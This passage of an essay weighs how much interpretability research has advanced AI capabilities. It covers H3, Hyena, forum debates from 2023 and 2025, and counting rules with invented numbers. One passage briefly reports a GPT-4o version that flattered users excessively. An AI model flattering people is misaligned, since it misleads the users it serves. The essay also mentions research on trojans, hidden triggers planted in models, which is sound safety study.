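There is much better evidence that circuit research influenced the design of new architectures. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) studies state space models, which keep a running memory of the text instead of comparing every pair of tokens, as attention does. For a text of N tokens, the computation grows with N² for attention and with N log N for the paper's design. At 8,192 tokens that is about 67 million against 106,000, ignoring constant factors that make the real gap much smaller. But state space models were worse than transformers at modelling language.

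Fu's team used two toy tasks to find out what was missing. In the induction task, a special symbol appears twice in a string of letters, and the model has to repeat the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and should answer "2". The team took the recall task from a 2016 paper. They cited *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* for the claim that such tasks account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt, which that paper had offered as a hypothesis.

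The table shows results for two earlier state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), and for the new layer, H3. The last two columns give perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Layer | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity alone | Perplexity with two attention layers |
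|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs lacked two abilities. They couldn't reliably remember the token that came after a particular event, and they couldn't compare tokens across the text. H3 supplies both:

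output = Q ⊙ D(S(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and ⊙ multiplies them component by component. S delays the keys so that each token is paired with the previous token's key, and D is a memory that lasts for the rest of the text.

In the recall example, one head can handle the key "a". When the model reads "2", the delayed key is "a", so the multiplication lets the value 2 into memory. The head does not store 4, 3 or 1 because their delayed keys are different. When "a" appears again, the query opens the last gate and the head outputs the stored 2.

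H3 is a clear case of reverse engineering helping people build a model. Its developers wrote that research into the mechanistic basis of transformers had "informed the design of H3" and the choice of tasks. They also credited linear attention, which approximates attention with less computation, and the gates in older recurrent networks.

The benefit of this influence is harder to judge. Without attention layers, H3 improved perplexity by 3.0 points over GSS. With two ordinary attention layers in each model, the difference shrank to 0.2. GSS had almost failed the induction task, yet its hybrid still beat the pure transformer. The team chose the hybrid H3 design for its larger models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Most of that design's benefit may therefore have come from mixing the two types of layer, which the GSS researchers had already tried.

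The tasks did not perfectly predict performance on real text either. S4D did better than GSS on both tasks but had worse perplexity.

### From H3 to Hyena

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, generalised H3. Hyena alternates two operations. A long filter mixes information from earlier tokens, and a gate then multiplies the result by numbers calculated from the current token:

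zₙ₊₁ = xₙ ⊙ (hₙ ∗ zₙ)

Here hₙ is a learned filter, ∗ applies it along the text, and xₙ is the gate. With particular filters, one round gives GSS and two give H3. The designer chooses the number of rounds.

Poli's team also drew on interpretability to choose its tests. It used induction, recall and similar tasks to identify three properties of attention that seemed to matter:

- The way attention mixes tokens depends on the text itself.
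- The number of parameters does not grow with the length of the text.
- Any token can influence any later one.

The researchers cite four papers on mechanistic interpretability as the basis for these tasks. One of them, the 2022 paper that first described grokking, reported a surprising training curve but did not reverse-engineer any network. So even "mechanistic interpretability" covers more than features and circuits in this citation. In their acknowledgements, the researchers also say the project would not have been possible without, among other things, work on the mechanistic understanding of transformers.

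A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. On texts of about 64,000 tokens, the Hyena operation ran 100 times faster than FlashAttention. A later survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), notes that Hyena may still fall short of attention at retrieving one specific token, which is close to what the recall task was meant to test. According to the survey, this weakness motivated later designs whose memory updates depend on the input. Induction heads may also have influenced those designs, but nearly all current language models still use attention.

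H3 and Hyena complicate the case for a narrow counting rule, because the clearest documented contribution to capabilities came from the discovery of a circuit rather than from an activation statistic. Excluding stability diagnostics would remove a lot of ordinary engineering from the total, but not this contribution.

### Why a citation shows contact and not dependence

A citation shows that researchers knew about a paper when they wrote theirs. They may have used it to choose a design, or found it later and cited it to justify a choice they had already made. Some researchers add citations to satisfy a reviewer. To show that their work depended on the paper, one would have to know what they would have done without it.

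The evidence is mixed on whether H3 depended on the research on induction heads. Associative recall was available in 2016 and requires the same two abilities as the induction task, so Fu's team could have arrived at a similar layer without that research. But the older designs scored 78% and 86% on recall, which might not have looked like a serious problem. Their scores of 7% and 36% on the induction task made the weakness much clearer.

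A missing citation is also weak evidence that two pieces of work are independent. Engineers learn from colleagues, code and blog posts, and they stop citing an idea once it is widely known. Huang's team might have picked up the view of a head as one combined matrix from people who had read Elhage's paper.

Citation counts that cover more papers help only a little in showing whether the two fields share methods and sources. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two language processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and found that researchers outside interpretability and analysis often cite work from that field. They also surveyed 138 people and read 556 papers to see how researchers used this work. Many new methods built on interpretability findings, but the most influential papers from outside the field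 tended to cite them without being driven by them.

The study by Mosbach and colleagues probably reveals little about training stability, because much of that literature appears elsewhere. Google's paper on its 22-billion-parameter vision transformer and the papers by Zhai's and Wortsman's teams appeared at the machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR. Mosbach and colleagues also studied a much broader category than circuit research, so a high citation count for that category doesn't necessarily mean that anyone used a circuit.

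Better evidence of dependence would be a statement from a training team that a particular feature or circuit had changed what the team did, along with a comparison showing what the team would have achieved otherwise. Fu and colleagues provide the statement, and their GSS hybrid is a rough version of the comparison. The stability work discussed so far provides neither.

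## What researchers have said about interpretability's capability cost

Citations can't show what engineers would have done without circuit research, so it helps to consider the opinions of people who know the field. Most of these opinions date from a burst of forum discussion in spring 2023, after the papers on H3 and Hyena had cited work on induction heads. Some writers thought interpretability research had almost no effect on capabilities, while others thought it was a serious danger. Few of them defined interpretability before estimating its effect, so readers have to infer from their examples what they counted.

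### The claim of "pretty much zero" cost

In *Request* (May 2023), Nate Soares asked people to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities and suggested that they work out how current systems function instead. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

One commenter replied that the two activities are hard to separate, because successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools, and good debugging tools speed up progress. The commenter thought it insane that people build complex deep-learning systems without the detailed analysis tools that are normal in computer graphics.

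Another commenter asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and wrote that such research had so far had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities", meaning capability spillover. The commenter was very probably Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who posts as "Dan H" and made nearly the same claim in another comment: "so far, transparency hasn't affected general capabilities".

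The two commenters could both be right, because they were discussing different things. The first meant any tool for inspecting a model's internal computations, which could include a dashboard of attention logits. Hendrycks meant research intended to make models transparent, and he counted only advances in the state of the art. The first also predicted what successful tools would do, while Hendrycks described the record so far.

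If the first scope applied, Google's 22-billion-parameter vision transformer, published earlier that year, would have been a fair answer to Hendrycks, because its developers found the exploding attention logits by looking inside the network. It still might not have satisfied him. In a separate exchange, a commenter with the same position, probably Hendrycks, called ImageNet accuracy the main measure of general capability in vision, and the Google model improved that score by only 0.2 points.

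A third commenter offered Hyena as an example. It falls within Hendrycks's scope because Hyena's developers drew on research into induction heads, so the commenter and Hendrycks do disagree. Who is right depends on whether Hyena was a substantial advance and whether the induction-head research was decisive. The commenter wrote only that Hyena might allow much longer texts if it worked as well as the paper claimed.

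Hendrycks also described how to test for spillover. If research improves its safety target and also something that indicates general ability, that is evidence of a capability gain. If it mainly improves the target, that is reasonable evidence that the research favours safety. His example was research on trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. It helps people understand trojans, and he didn't see it making models better at coding.

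Stability diagnostics fail this test because their purpose is to make training work better. Someone who applied the test strictly would classify them as capabilities research and exclude them from interpretability's capability spillover. But the test can become circular. The commenter who named ImageNet also wrote that if robustness research became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, safety researchers should work on something else. That is sensible advice for choosing projects, but using it to decide what counts as interpretability guarantees a low measure of spillover, because any method that improves capabilities then stops counting as interpretability.

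### Hobbhahn and Chan's three paths

In April 2023, alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked how much mechanistic interpretability research people should publish, and described three ways this research could advance AI capabilities.

The first is direct insight, in which an attempt to make a network easier to interpret also makes it more capable. They knew of no case where this had happened. The closest was SoLU, an altered network component that had made networks somewhat more interpretable with almost no loss in performance.

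The second is motivation, where a finding gives someone else an idea for a better model. They give two examples, both recent papers that cited the induction-head research as a core motivation. They add that the people who wrote them confirmed this, which is better evidence than a citation alone.

The third is faster iteration. If a tool could reliably detect whether a network had learned a concept, or which circuit was responsible, developers could fine-tune the network towards that concept in fewer attempts.

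Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that work on interpreting concrete networks had led to very few capability gains beyond the two papers. They thought most progress had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error. They also expected interpretability's potential for capability gains to be proportional to its usefulness for alignment, so the lack of gains might only mean that it was still too weak to matter.

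Stability diagnostics fit Hobbhahn and Chan's third path closely, except that they detect a growing logit or a shrinking gradient instead of a concept. Moonshot AI recorded each head's maximum logit during training and corrected the heads that needed it, without a separate investigation. The third path was mostly hypothetical as Hobbhahn and Chan described it, but it would have been the most used of the three if they had counted such work.

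A commenter on their post quoted the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who imagined a similar but much broader path. 1a3orn pictured interpretability as a software package used by everyone who uses PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks. In five years capabilities might then be six months further ahead, but everyone could look inside their models fairly easily, and 1a3orn preferred that world. Such a package would presumably include activation norms and entropies, which are among the first things a developer would want to see.

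### Why the type of technique is a poor guide to risk

Hobbhahn and Chan suggested that risk depends on the kind of finding. Foundational insights carry more risk because they can change architectures or training methods. Detection techniques such as probing seem safer because they usually have no major implications. A paper that finds one more circuit carries very little risk.

Maximum attention logits don't fit this ranking. Logging them is a detection technique that involves even less insight into the model than probing does, yet the readings led developers to change the attention mechanism in one case and the optimiser in another. They had this effect because an engineer who saw a high value already had a remedy, or could work one out from the formula for attention. A probe that finds a direction for French text gives a training team nothing comparable to fix. The ranking may still work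 for the research Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind, but it can't be extended to every method of looking inside a model.

They based their publishing advice on the ranking. Researchers would first send risky work to a small trusted group, then perhaps post it on an alignment forum, and only later submit it to a conference. Soares was stricter in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported interpretability research but encouraged researchers to keep their work closed where their understanding could significantly advance the frontier. His condition depends on a finding's effect, so it would cover an interpretability researcher's new stability diagnostic whether or not the diagnostic counts as interpretability.

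### Casper's question about the category

Hobbhahn and Chan invited other researchers to comment, and Stephen Casper, then at MIT, asked whether mechanistic interpretability was the right category to worry about. He thought the problem might be a special case of a wider one, since any basic research on machine learning can end up advancing capabilities. He also expected different types of interpretability research to have very different effects.

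Casper had a broad definition of interpretability in mind. He listed adversarial training (training on inputs designed to fool the model), modularity techniques and compression among the interpretability tools that tend to reduce performance somewhat. Each tends to make a network somewhat easier to interpret. He acknowledged exceptions, such as model-editing tools and some architectures.

Including these tools in the total would make part of interpretability's capability spillover negative. Stability diagnostics would push the total in the other direction, and the sum would be almost meaningless, because a funder who learned that the net effect was small would not know whether it came from two small effects or two large ones that cancelled out. Casper's question therefore seems more useful than most of the answers people gave in 2023, because it can be answered by estimating the effect of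 each kind of work separately instead of arguing about the boundary of the field.

Neel Nanda, who had led the reverse engineering of the grokking network, proposed a narrower test. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought tracking indirect effects, such as attracting people to the field, was too hard and too paralysing to be worthwhile. QK-Clip plainly helps capabilities work directly, but whether it adds to understanding depends on whether knowing that some heads have huge logits counts as understanding a model.

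Nanda thought interpretability had so far had little impact on either capabilities or alignment, mainly because researchers weren't very good at it yet. A contributor who signed as Richard favoured publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work and thought its capability cost was far down the list of things to worry about.

### One technology tree

Another contributor, who signed as Lucius, thought interpretability research would not continue to have so little effect on capabilities. He wrote that aligning a language model properly might require enough understanding to write one by hand in C, without numerical training, that matches GPT-2, a model from 2019. He expected that level of insight to bring a high risk of massive capability gains, because people had found current architectures mostly through not-very-educated guesswork.

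A comment under the post makes the same argument with a similar example about C, so Lucius probably wrote that too. The commenter calls alignment and capabilities "all one tech tree", as in a strategy game where one discovery unlocks others. Quantum mechanics doesn't have separate branches for bombs and reactors, and the commenter expected the same of neural network theory. In this view, people's abilities to align a network and to improve it both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it.

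Stability diagnostics don't fit that proportion well, because they have helped people train larger models without helping anyone check whether a model is honest. One could reasonably reply that they help us understand the training process and not the trained network, but that concedes that interpretability research has separate branches after all. At least one branch, the work on keeping logits and gradients within limits, improves training long before it contributes to alignment.

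The proportionality claim may be more plausible for reverse engineering. Someone who knew exactly how a model performs a task could probably use that knowledge both to check and to improve the model. Nobody understood a large model that well in 2023, so the claim was a prediction.

### Gradient flow and quantisation

A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post gave more practical examples of leakage. In these, research helps people better understand what networks are doing, and someone then uses that understanding to build a larger or more complicated network that nobody understands. Perhaps the research helped them with "a key detail about gradient flow in a deep network", or let them quantise a network better, meaning store its numbers with fewer digits so that it runs faster.

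James Payor appears to have written the comment, because another commenter disagreed with him by name over a claim in it. Payor warned that his examples weren't great, and he was right, because both concern activation and weight statistics, which may not count as interpretability. Glorot and Bengio were already studying how gradients flow through deep networks in 2010, and better quantisation usually depends on knowing the range and outliers of a layer's weights.

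When Nanda asked him to explain, Payor apparently gave a different example of work that had probably been harmful to publish, Anthropic's circuit research on transformers. He admired the work but feared that it inspired projects like Hyena. So the leaks he described came from the kind of research behind stability diagnostics, but he wanted people to publish reverse engineering less widely. Only the Hyena example connects the capability spillover to the research he blamed for it. He also conceded that not much had happened yet in either direction.

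### Credit for the same improvements

The classification came up again two years later in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), but this time Christopher Potts of Stanford University wanted the improvements to count. He was preparing for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire had organised. He set out the objections he often heard from sceptics, including the complaint that interpretability had produced no major innovations.

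He answered first with specific cases. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus had used a new method of attributing a network's decisions to find a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier. Induction heads had led to better state space models, including H3, and the discovery of register tokens had improved vision transformers. (Register tokens are extra, blank tokens that give the network somewhere to store information.)

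Potts's second, much broader answer was that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. His example was the study of attention outliers and attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their content. He accepted that much of this analysis was ad hoc and relied on intuition, unlike the structured analysis typical of interpretability research, "but it is still interpretability work". He also thought interpretability "in a broad sense" had guided improvements to positional encodings, the signals that give a transformer the order of its tokens. Those improvements had helped make today's very long context windows possible.

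Potts's definition would almost certainly include the research on stability. Zhai's team studied how networks learn when it traced falling attention entropy to growing weights, and the Qwen team's gating experiments were explicitly about outliers. If this work counts, QK normalisation and part of the gains in recent large models can be credited to interpretability.

A laboratory that counts QK normalisation among interpretability's achievements must also count it as capability spillover when it reports how much interpretability has accelerated AI. Potts did not discuss this consequence, because he was answering people who think interpretability is useless and he regards better models as a success. He also wanted the field to produce more improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety". A researcher who excludes stability work to keep measured spillover low likewise can't cite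 that work when a sceptic asks for results.

Potts wrote that interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer yet, which makes its contribution to capabilities harder to accept. His example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions given to the model. As far as the public knew, circuit analysis played no part. By his account, interpretability has contributed a great deal to capabilities and little to safety. If interpretability were defined narrowly, both contributions would be small. Someone who judges a field by the ratio of its safety benefit to its contribution to capabilities would much prefer the narrowly defined one, even though the research would be the same.

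Work that counts to interpretability's credit can still be left out of its capability cost when the two answer different questions. Potts asked whether analysing networks helps people improve them, and logging attention logits is a form of analysis. A funder deciding whether to make one more grant for circuit research can leave the logits out, because training teams would log them anyway.

### Judging research by its usefulness

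The boundary has become less clear since some researchers began to favour "pragmatic" interpretability, which Nanda championed in December 2025. This approach values methods for their usefulness on concrete tasks and doesn't require complete reverse engineering. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that usefulness is not the same as understanding. It gives the example of activation oracles, which operate on activations to answer questions about a model's internal states, but which it considers closer to a learned interface than to an explanation. Their answers might also be hallucinated. It argues that researchers should be honest about whether they are trying to understand the machine or to improve a metric.

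Training engineers use whatever internal numbers help them keep the loss down. A purely pragmatic definition of interpretability would therefore include stability diagnostics unless it also specified which tasks count. If the tasks had to concern safety, such as detecting deception, the definition would exclude the diagnostics because of the task they serve, not the method they use.

### Which disagreements remain once the scopes match

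The table compares the main positions. The second column infers each scope from the speaker's own examples.

| Speaker | What the speaker seems to count | Would stability diagnostics count? | Effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Research meant to make models transparent | No | Almost none so far |
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Interpreting concrete networks, their concepts and circuits | Not discussed, though they fit the third path | Very few gains so far, perhaps more later |
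| Casper | Tools that make networks easier to interpret, including compression | Unclear | Often negative |
| Lucius | Understanding how a network computes | Barely | Almost none until the field succeeds, then large |
| Payor | Work that leaves people understanding networks better | Yes, judging by the gradient example | Little so far, plausibly terrible |
| Potts | Analysis of how networks learn and behave | Yes | Many fundamental improvements |

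Much of the apparent conflict between Hendrycks and Potts comes from using different scopes for interpretability. If stability diagnostics and studies of outliers count, Hendrycks's "pretty much zero" is false, though nothing he wrote suggests that he would defend it for that scope. If they don't count, Potts loses his broadest argument and keeps a short list of cases. They would still disagree about how much H3, register tokens and similar discoveries were worth. They also wrote two years apart, so some of the difference may be that more had happened by 2025.

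Other disagreements are about facts. One commenter thought that Chris Olah's interpretability articles made people better machine-learning engineers, and another thought they were only interesting and well presented. They discussed betting on whether any of his interpretability pieces would make the top ten if someone asked good engineers what to read. The doubter's stated odds of about 4 to 1 imply a 20% chance. The other wanted odds of 2 to 1 in their favour, which makes sense only if they put the chance above a third. So the two were closer than they sounded, and a survey could settle the question.

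Estimates of the overall effect differ more. A researcher known for early work on training models with human feedback guessed that if 10% of researchers worked on safety and ignored spillover completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The same researcher guessed that adding 10% more people to capabilities research would speed it up by perhaps 3%, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work and computing power is a bottleneck. Another commenter thought that publication norms like those Hobbhahn and Chan proposed could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%. The guesses about safety research and publication norms are at least tenfold apart, and differences in scope explain only part of the gap. Both concern research by people who care about safety, so they largely leave out the engineers who stabilise training runs.

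### How much weight the opinions deserve

These opinions are good evidence of what people mean by interpretability and weak evidence of how much it advances capabilities. Nearly all the claims about actual spillover in 2023 rest on H3 and Hyena. Because these people had all heard about the same two papers, their opinions are not independent observations. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, which discusses H3, recalls that worry about the H3 paper on Twitter helped prompt the post on publishing. The commenter is presumably Chan, since he mentions discussing the matter with Hobbhahn. He also writes that H3 should not change anyone's view much in either direction.

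Interpretability researchers also have some incentive to play down capability spillover when they address an alignment forum, and to play up the benefits when they address sceptical colleagues. Admissions against the speaker's interest are more credible, such as Nanda's remark that his field had done little for alignment and Potts's admission about safety.

None of them estimated how much stability diagnostics in particular had contributed. The engineers who decide when to stop a run or change an optimiser are best placed to do so, but they took little visible part in these discussions.

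## How the capability cost changes with the counting rule

Most people who argued about interpretability's capability cost never said how they would calculate it. The calculation requires a list of capability gains, a figure for what the research cost, and a counting rule for both. Two people who agree on every fact can still reach answers where one is several times larger than the other, because they use different rules or because one of them uses two rules at once.

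### Four counting rules

- By method: work counts as interpretability if it identifies features or circuits. The discovery of induction heads counts, and a plot of maximum attention logits doesn't.
- By object: work counts if it studies a model's internals, for any purpose. Both examples count.
- By community: work counts if the people who did it call themselves interpretability researchers. A stability diagnostic counts if one of them devised it.
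- By counterfactual: a capability gain counts if it would not have come without the research, or would have come later.

Applying the counterfactual rule requires specifying which research to suppose had never happened. If that is circuit research, a diagnostic that a training team could not have built without circuit findings counts as capability spillover, even if the team never looked at a circuit.

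The community rule is the easiest to apply and the easiest to abuse. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes "safety by association", in which work by safety teams or famous safety researchers gets the safety label by default, even if it would look like an ordinary capabilities paper with a different framing and different names on it. Under the community rule, a laboratory could lower interpretability's measured capability cost by moving its stability engineers to another department, so that their work no longer counted as interpretability.

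Applying any of the rules to thousands of papers also introduces errors, separate from any disagreement over definitions. Mosbach and colleagues used a definition even broader than the object rule, covering the behaviour of language systems as well as their inner workings. They couldn't read every paper in their citation graph, so they trained a classifier to predict each paper's subject area from its title and abstract. On two sets of papers with known labels, it identified interpretability and analysis work with 78% and 88% accuracy.

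### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that seven capability gains came from looking inside models over some period, two from circuit work and five from stability diagnostics. Mechanistic research cost 100 units and diagnostic work cost 400. Interpretability researchers devised one of the five diagnostics, at a cost of 25 units, and a tenth of the diagnostic gains (half a gain) depended on mechanistic results.

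| Counting rule | Capability gains | Spending | Gains per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method (narrow) | 2 | 100 | 0.020 |
| Object (broad) | 7 | 500 | 0.014 |
| Community | 3 | 125 | 0.024 |
| Counterfactual, for mechanistic research | 2.5 | 100 | 0.025 |
| Broad gains over narrow spending | 7 | 100 | 0.070 |

Switching from the narrow rule to the broad one multiplies the total gains by 3.5 but lowers the gains per unit by 30%. The rate falls because the stability diagnostics produced only 5/400, or 0.0125 per unit. With these numbers, including the diagnostics makes interpretability look worse by total gains but better by gains per unit.

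The order would reverse if diagnostic work had cost less than 250 units. It would then have produced more gains per unit than circuit work, and the broad average would have been the higher one. It is hard to know whether actual spending is above or below that figure. Logging a norm costs almost nothing, but it is expensive to pay people to read the logs and to run the tests they need to interpret them.

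The figure in the last row of the table, 0.070, is 3.5 times the narrow figure and five times the broad one because it counts gains under the broad rule and spending under the narrow one. I doubt anybody would do this deliberately, but it is an easy mistake, because grants for circuit research have published sizes, while the cost of diagnostics is part of training budgets that companies don't publish. An analyst would get this figure by collecting every reported success from looking inside models and dividing the gains by the only budget on record.

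### Where the answer flips

The counterfactual figure depends on d, the share of diagnostic gains that needed mechanistic results. The gains attributed to mechanistic research are 2 + 5d, so the figure per unit is (2 + 5d)/100.

| Share d | Gains charged | Gains per unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.020 |
| One tenth | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| One fifth | 3 | 0.030 |
| One half | 4.5 | 0.045 |
| All | 7 | 0.070 |

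The mismatched figure of 0.070 is correct only if every diagnostic gain depended on circuit research. If more than half of the gains did (d > 0.5), 0.070 is closer to the true value than the narrow figure of 0.020. Below half, the narrow figure is closer.

A funder's decision may change at a much lower value of d. Suppose the money could go instead to a safety project that yields 0.030 capability gains per unit. Circuit research then has the smaller capability cost only if d is below one fifth. None of the fixes in the stability work described earlier demonstrably needed a feature or a circuit, so I think d is more likely to be near zero than above one fifth. I base this on published papers, which leave out a lot.

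The counterfactual rule also applies to the two circuit gains, and H3 might have arrived without circuit research. If only one of the two gains depended on that research, the capability cost becomes (1 + 5d)/100, which is below the narrow figure of 0.020 when d is less than one fifth. The counterfactual rule can therefore give a lower capability cost than the method rule as well as a higher one.

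### Gains that come earlier

Most discoveries would eventually have happened without any particular line of research, so the counterfactual rule usually has to measure how much that research sped them up. Most of the researchers Mosbach and colleagues surveyed agreed that progress in language processing would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability and analysis work.

A dispute in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* shows how much the counting rule matters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop it, and OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT amounted to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities and attributed most of that to RLHF. Another called this unreasonable, arguing that someone would have closed the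 gap between what language models could do and what the public thought they could do "sooner or later". This commenter thought it made more sense to ask how many dollars had been moved forward in time, and by how much.

They then discovered that they were using different denominators. The first commenter was counting all AI investment, including internal spending at companies such as Google, which came to perhaps $200–500 billion a year. An extra $10 billion was only 2–5% of that, a figure the second commenter readily accepted. They now agreed on what they were estimating, but their estimates still differed by a factor of four to eight. One was that ChatGPT would make advanced AI arrive 1–4 weeks sooner, and the other was 8–16 weeks.

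The invented example changes in the same way. If circuit research brought its 2.5 gains forward by one year, and each gain stays useful for five years before something better replaces it, then each counts as a fifth of a gain. That makes 0.5 in total, or 0.005 per unit. The broad rule's 0.014 isn't directly comparable, because it includes no discount for what would have happened anyway.

### Credit that adds up to more than the total

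If half a gain needed both a circuit finding and a diagnostic, removing either one would lose it. The counterfactual rule therefore charges the half to circuit research, and charges it again to diagnostic work when that is assessed. The charges are 2.5 for circuit research and 5 for diagnostic work, which add up to 7.5 although there are only seven gains. One party to the RLHF dispute complained of the same problem, saying that if every cause were credited as generously as ChatGPT was, the effects would add up to far more than there was to explain.

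Economists often use Shapley values to divide credit among joint causes. The method adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each cause with the average of what it added. If a gain needs two causes, it appears only when the second is added, so each cause gets half the credit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used this method to divide progress in image recognition among computing power, data and algorithms, and found that algorithms had mattered about as much as computing power. In the invented example, the shared half splits into two quarters. Mechanistic research gets 2.25 gains (0.0225 per unit) and diagnostic work gets 4.75 (about 0.012 per unit), for a total of seven.

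Shapley values are useful for dividing credit for past results, but they are a poor guide to what to do next. A funder who cancels the circuit grant loses the entire half gain, not just the quarter credited to the grant.

### Counting gains or weighing them

The example treats all seven gains as equal, but the gains on a real list would differ in size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use a unit that would account for this, the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs 50 units of computing power to match what the old one does with 100, its gain is 2.

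Weighting each gain by its size can reverse the earlier result. If each circuit gain cuts training compute by 1% and each diagnostic gain cuts it by 4%, the totals are roughly 2 and 20 percentage points. Circuit work still scores 0.020 per unit, but diagnostics score 0.050 and the broad average is 0.044, more than twice the narrow figure.

Gundlach and colleagues improved several parts of a small language model one at a time and multiplied the gains, which predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times. When they made the changes together, the gain was 7.9 times. Counting each discovery at its separately measured size can therefore overstate the total. The measured size also depends on the error target, as a transformer's advantage over an older recurrent network was 7.9 times at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one.

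Compute-equivalent gain is hard to apply to stability fixes because a run that diverges never reaches the target, so the ratio of compute needed without the fix to compute needed with it has no finite value. One alternative is to compare expected compute. If a run fails with probability p and a failed run uses as much compute as a successful one, a team needs 1/(1 − p) runs on average to get one success. Cutting p from 30% to 5% lowers this from 1.43 to 1.05, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.36. However, companies don't publish their actual failure rates. The rate without the fix would also have to be the rate with the next-best remedy, since a team without a good diagnostic would probably lower the learning rate and continue.

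### When the inflation argument is right

People who want to exclude stability diagnostics often say that including them inflates the capability cost of mechanistic research. They are clearly right about the 0.070 figure, and they are also right when someone treats a correct average as the effect of one more project.

Suppose that the 100 units of mechanistic research covered 50 projects, and that both capability gains trace to a single project, as H3 and Hyena both trace to research on induction heads. The average is 0.04 gains per project, but 49 of the 50 projects contributed nothing. A new project will probably contribute nothing either, but if it resembles the one that led to both gains, it could contribute far more than the average.

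For diagnostics, the gap between the average project's effect and the next project's may be wider still, because every company that trains large models has a strong commercial reason to keep its runs stable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, makes the general point that a researcher who joins a crowded problem should expect a smaller marginal effect. One more outside project on attention logits might therefore change little, even though attention logits have mattered a great deal.

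Mosbach and colleagues ran into this problem in their survey, where respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. The researchers suggest that insiders may be judging the average paper while outsiders mostly read the papers that stand out, and they ask which of the two a field should be held accountable for. I think a funder worried about acceleration should care about the mean effect, including rare large values, because a single induction-head paper can outweigh 49 harmless ones. But she should estimate that mean for the kind of project she is considering.

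### When the shared-toolkit argument is right

Others object that leaving diagnostics out artificially splits one set of tools into two. They are right to the extent that diagnostic and interpretability work actually contribute to each other, and the effect on total capability spillover depends on what is contributed and in which direction.

Software is the simplest case. Suppose that 20 of the 100 mechanistic units paid for a library that reads out activations, and training teams built their dashboards on it. Without the grant, the teams would have written their own library, perhaps a few months later, so d is above zero but small. If the training teams wrote the library and circuit researchers borrowed it, the correction goes the other way. If the researchers would have needed 25 more units to build it themselves, the full cost of circuit research is 125 units, and its figure falls from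 0.020 to 0.016.

If the counting rule includes researchers who move into capability work, it's unclear whether interpretability funding speeds up that work or slows it down. For example, a researcher might spend three years on circuits with a grant and then join a team that trains models. If the grant drew her into the field, her later engineering counts as capability spillover. If she would otherwise have joined the training team three years earlier, the grant delayed some capability work. Counting the people who move between the fields can't distinguish these cases, although asking them what they would have done might.

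A method that both fields use, such as looking at the query-key matrix, raises d only if the engineers got it from circuit research.

The shared-toolkit argument is strongest when one team in a single laboratory does both kinds of work on one budget. Nobody can defensibly divide that team's 500 units between the two, so 7/500 is the only ratio with a known numerator and denominator. Otherwise, the argument is a reason to estimate d, but it doesn't justify counting all five diagnostic gains toward the total for circuit grants.

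### Safety benefits under the same rule

Capability spillover matters mainly relative to the research's safety benefits, and it is just as easy to mix counting rules when making that comparison. The example could also include some invented safety benefits, four from circuit work and one from diagnostics.

| Safety benefits counted | Capability gains counted | Benefits per gain |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 4 | Narrow: 2 | 2.0 |
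| Broad: 5 | Broad: 7 | 0.71 |
| Narrow: 4 | Broad: 7 | 0.57 |
| Broad: 5 | Narrow: 2 | 2.5 |

Neither the third row nor the fourth is the right choice, though a critic of interpretability would be tempted by the third and an advocate by the fourth. The two rows differ by more than a factor of four.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes that safety researchers try to improve the ratio of safety benefits to capability gains, and recommends that cautious researchers avoid adding to general capabilities at all. But a ratio hides scale. A programme with 40 benefits and 20 gains has the same ratio as one with 4 and 2, though it speeds up AI ten times as much. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, defines the change in capability and the change in safe behaviour as separate quantities. Reporting both numbers seems safer than reporting only their ratio.

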